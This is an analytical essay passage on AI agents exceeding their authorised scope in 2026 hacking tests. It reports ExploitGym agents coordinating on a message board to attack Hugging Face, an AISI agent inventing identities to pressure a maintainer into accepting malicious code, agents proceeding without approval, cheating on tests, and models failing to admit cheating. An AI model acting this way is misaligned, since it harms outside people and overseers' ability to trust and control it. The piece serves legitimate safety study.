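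The agents knew they had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this *social engineering*, or tricking a person into giving access. But METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. "However task impossible, peers doing it," one reasoned. "We should continue." METR searched all the records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

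### How often agents overreach

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. If there were at least 20,000, at most 6% used the message board and at most 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. But of the 533 active agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. An agent's chance of attacking therefore depended heavily on whether it had encountered other agents that were attacking.

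Agents' use of the board also depended on the task. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own later that month. It was running a hacking exercise on a simulated network and had given the agents real internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. The rate varied a great deal between models:

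| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it thought several cases had come close to causing it.

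The 21% for Mythos 5 may be too high for an agent that starts fresh. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online. Because the runs could influence one another, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs.

AISI had also been measuring cheating, which it defines as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least occasionally in its hacking tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit to cheating. These rates can't be compared directly with the 19 actions, because a model can break a rule of the exercise without affecting anyone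 outside it.

### A better-behaved model that attacks more often

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its assigned scope when given a difficult or impossible ExploitGym task. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its production safeguards, compared with 0.0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also compared the two models in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

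AISI got a very different result when it placed agents in a fully simulated world and recorded how often they completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were out of scope. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that AISI found Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Both models ran without OpenAI's filters for hacking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked a human for approval, then continued without receiving it.

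Both sets of results could be right. AISI's figures count completed attacks, so they combine how often a model tries with how often it succeeds. If both models had tried in 40% of runs, Astra would need to succeed in 73% of its attempts and Sol in about 16% to produce AISI's figures. Astra is much better at hacking, so some of the increase could come from greater ability rather than more frequent attempts.

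A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its results show. In AISI's simulation, a suspicious model might behave especially well to pass the test, or it might attack freely because it thinks the maintainer isn't real. AISI said it couldn't be certain when the agent in its July incident understood that it was acting in the real world.

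In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published those tests, so it is unclear whether the model was worse than its predecessor or OpenAI had become stricter.

### Three time horizons for one model

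Cheating has also made it hard to measure what the models can do. METR's June estimate of the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated (METR, 2026).

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
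| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what its tasks can measure |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It completes three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, which is the usual method, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if METR discards the cheating runs. The 50% horizon is therefore below 20 hours on the usual method and above 20 hours on the other two.

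Each method also measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as failure shows how long a task the model will complete honestly, but may underrate its ability, since it might have managed some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success shows how long a task the model will get a passing score on, whether or not it cheats. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest value puts Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

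Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so cheating affected the tasks that determine the horizon. Cheating was already common on long tasks earlier in the year. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of a METR report, says it occurred in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. This fits Soares's argument that long tasks demand persistence in getting past obstacles. But the examples include searching for hidden test cases, which harms nobody outside the test. They show that a model will break rules to get a score, but optimising the wider world is a further step.

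### What could explain the overreach

The conjecture is one explanation for these cases. Another is that developers rewarded their models for passing tests by any means, so the models learned to cheat. A third is that the testers left the limits unclear or set up the tasks wrongly. Each explanation predicts overreach in somewhat different circumstances and suggests a different remedy.

| Explanation | When an agent should overreach | What should stop it |
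|---|---|---|
| The conjecture | When something blocks its purpose and harmless methods fail, even in ways nobody rewarded | Making interference impossible, unrewarding or too costly |
| Rewarded cheating | In ways that resemble what earned reward in training | Training that no longer rewards it |
| Unclear or misconfigured limits | When it doesn't know an action is forbidden, or has no permitted way to finish | Clear instructions and solvable tasks |

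Confusion about the limits can't explain much of the Hugging Face attack. The agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another method. Many also wrote that their actions were out of scope. Misconfigured tasks explain much more, as the concentration on unsolved tasks shows. They explain why the agents looked for another method, but not why they were willing to use one that went through someone else's servers.

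AISI's incident fits this explanation better. Its prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but OpenAI notes that it gave no explicit rules for using the internet. AISI adds that nobody told the agents to avoid social engineering. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task. Yet in some runs the agent went beyond its task even though it had everything it needed to finish as intended.

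Instructions can still have a large effect. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used its production system prompt, which encourages models to stay within bounds, and the software that normally surrounds the model. Many agents already knew the bounds, so the prompt probably worked less by informing them than by making them give the bounds more weight relative to the task. However, OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

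There is strong evidence that OpenAI had rewarded overreach during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another task, an agent had to make a post on a simulated social media site show a particular time, although the site had no way of setting one. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning from training runs that contributed to the research model and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased as training went on.

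Even the message board originated in training. In May, an agent needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. The request was innocent, but OpenAI found that training had reinforced such improvised communication and that the more serious cases rose sharply during one run.

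This history helps to explain why some agents on the board gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer, which the conjecture doesn't explain. One agent with a large remaining budget objected at first that ending its run would forfeit its chance. It agreed after others urged it on, reasoning that its chance was probably near zero anyway. A planner that cares only about its own task would gain nothing from this, however poor its prospects. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes that they carried the habit over to agents they were never meant to interact with.

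### Can training remove the problem?

These explanations overlap, because ordinary training that rewards results by any means could produce systems that meet all four conditions for interference. If learned cheating is the whole problem, a developer should be able to fix the faulty tasks and rewards and still have an equally capable system that stays within its scope. But if the conjecture is right, the system's ability to remove obstacles will carry over to new ones, and it should overreach again in situations that the repaired training didn't cover.

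Astra is the closest thing so far to a test of whether ability and overreach must rise together. OpenAI changed both the model's initial training data and the way it graded the model's later training. Astra became more capable while its rate of overreach on the ExploitGym test fell to zero, which suggests the two need not rise together. AISI's simulation is evidence on the other side, because overreach was common in a situation somewhat different from the one OpenAI had been trying to fix. But an incomplete fix could produce the same result, especially in a model that had become better at carrying out attacks.

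The AI Scientist offers a little evidence from earlier models, which were trained much less heavily on results than the agents of 2026. Training that rewarded cheating is therefore a less likely explanation for the longer time limit. But imitation of human programmers easily explains it, and nobody would expect imitation to lead from extending a time limit to attacking another company.

Most of the evidence about training comes from OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question from METR's own inquiry. An outside team with access to the training could test this by comparing two versions of a model, one trained with the faulty tasks and one without. The team could give both an impossible task from a field neither was trained on, such as a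 synthesis with a missing ingredient. If only the version trained on faulty tasks acted outside its assigned task, learned cheating would be the better explanation. If both did so at similar rates, the conjecture would look much stronger.

### Hacking tests and ordinary work

All the 2026 incidents and attack rates come from unusual work. An agent in a hacking test has already been told to break into computers, so attacking the wrong machine only changes the target, while a chemistry agent would have to switch from making a molecule to deceiving someone. OpenAI and AISI had also turned off safeguards that the public versions of these models have. OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before an agent takes them, on a set of runs from the break-in and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

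The figures therefore don't measure how likely an office assistant is to attack someone. Agents also overstepped in the office tasks of *Task Success Is Not Enough*, but often because a request was ambiguous. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and workplace tests, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take actions such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. The change is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't show how often either model oversteps.

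There were no reports of overreach from two long and difficult projects, the Riemann proof and the July 2026 port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. This is evidence against the idea that any such task will lead an agent to interfere. The two projects may also have differed from ExploitGym's worst tasks in having a permitted way to finish.

A lack of reports is more reassuring the more carefully people have looked. An OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to such a board again, and they decided the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Smaller acts of overreach in an ordinary software project could easily go unnoticed for longer. AISI found most of its 19 actions by searching the records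 of all 122 runs after a single alert. A similar search of the records from the Bun port would be much better evidence than the absence of complaints.
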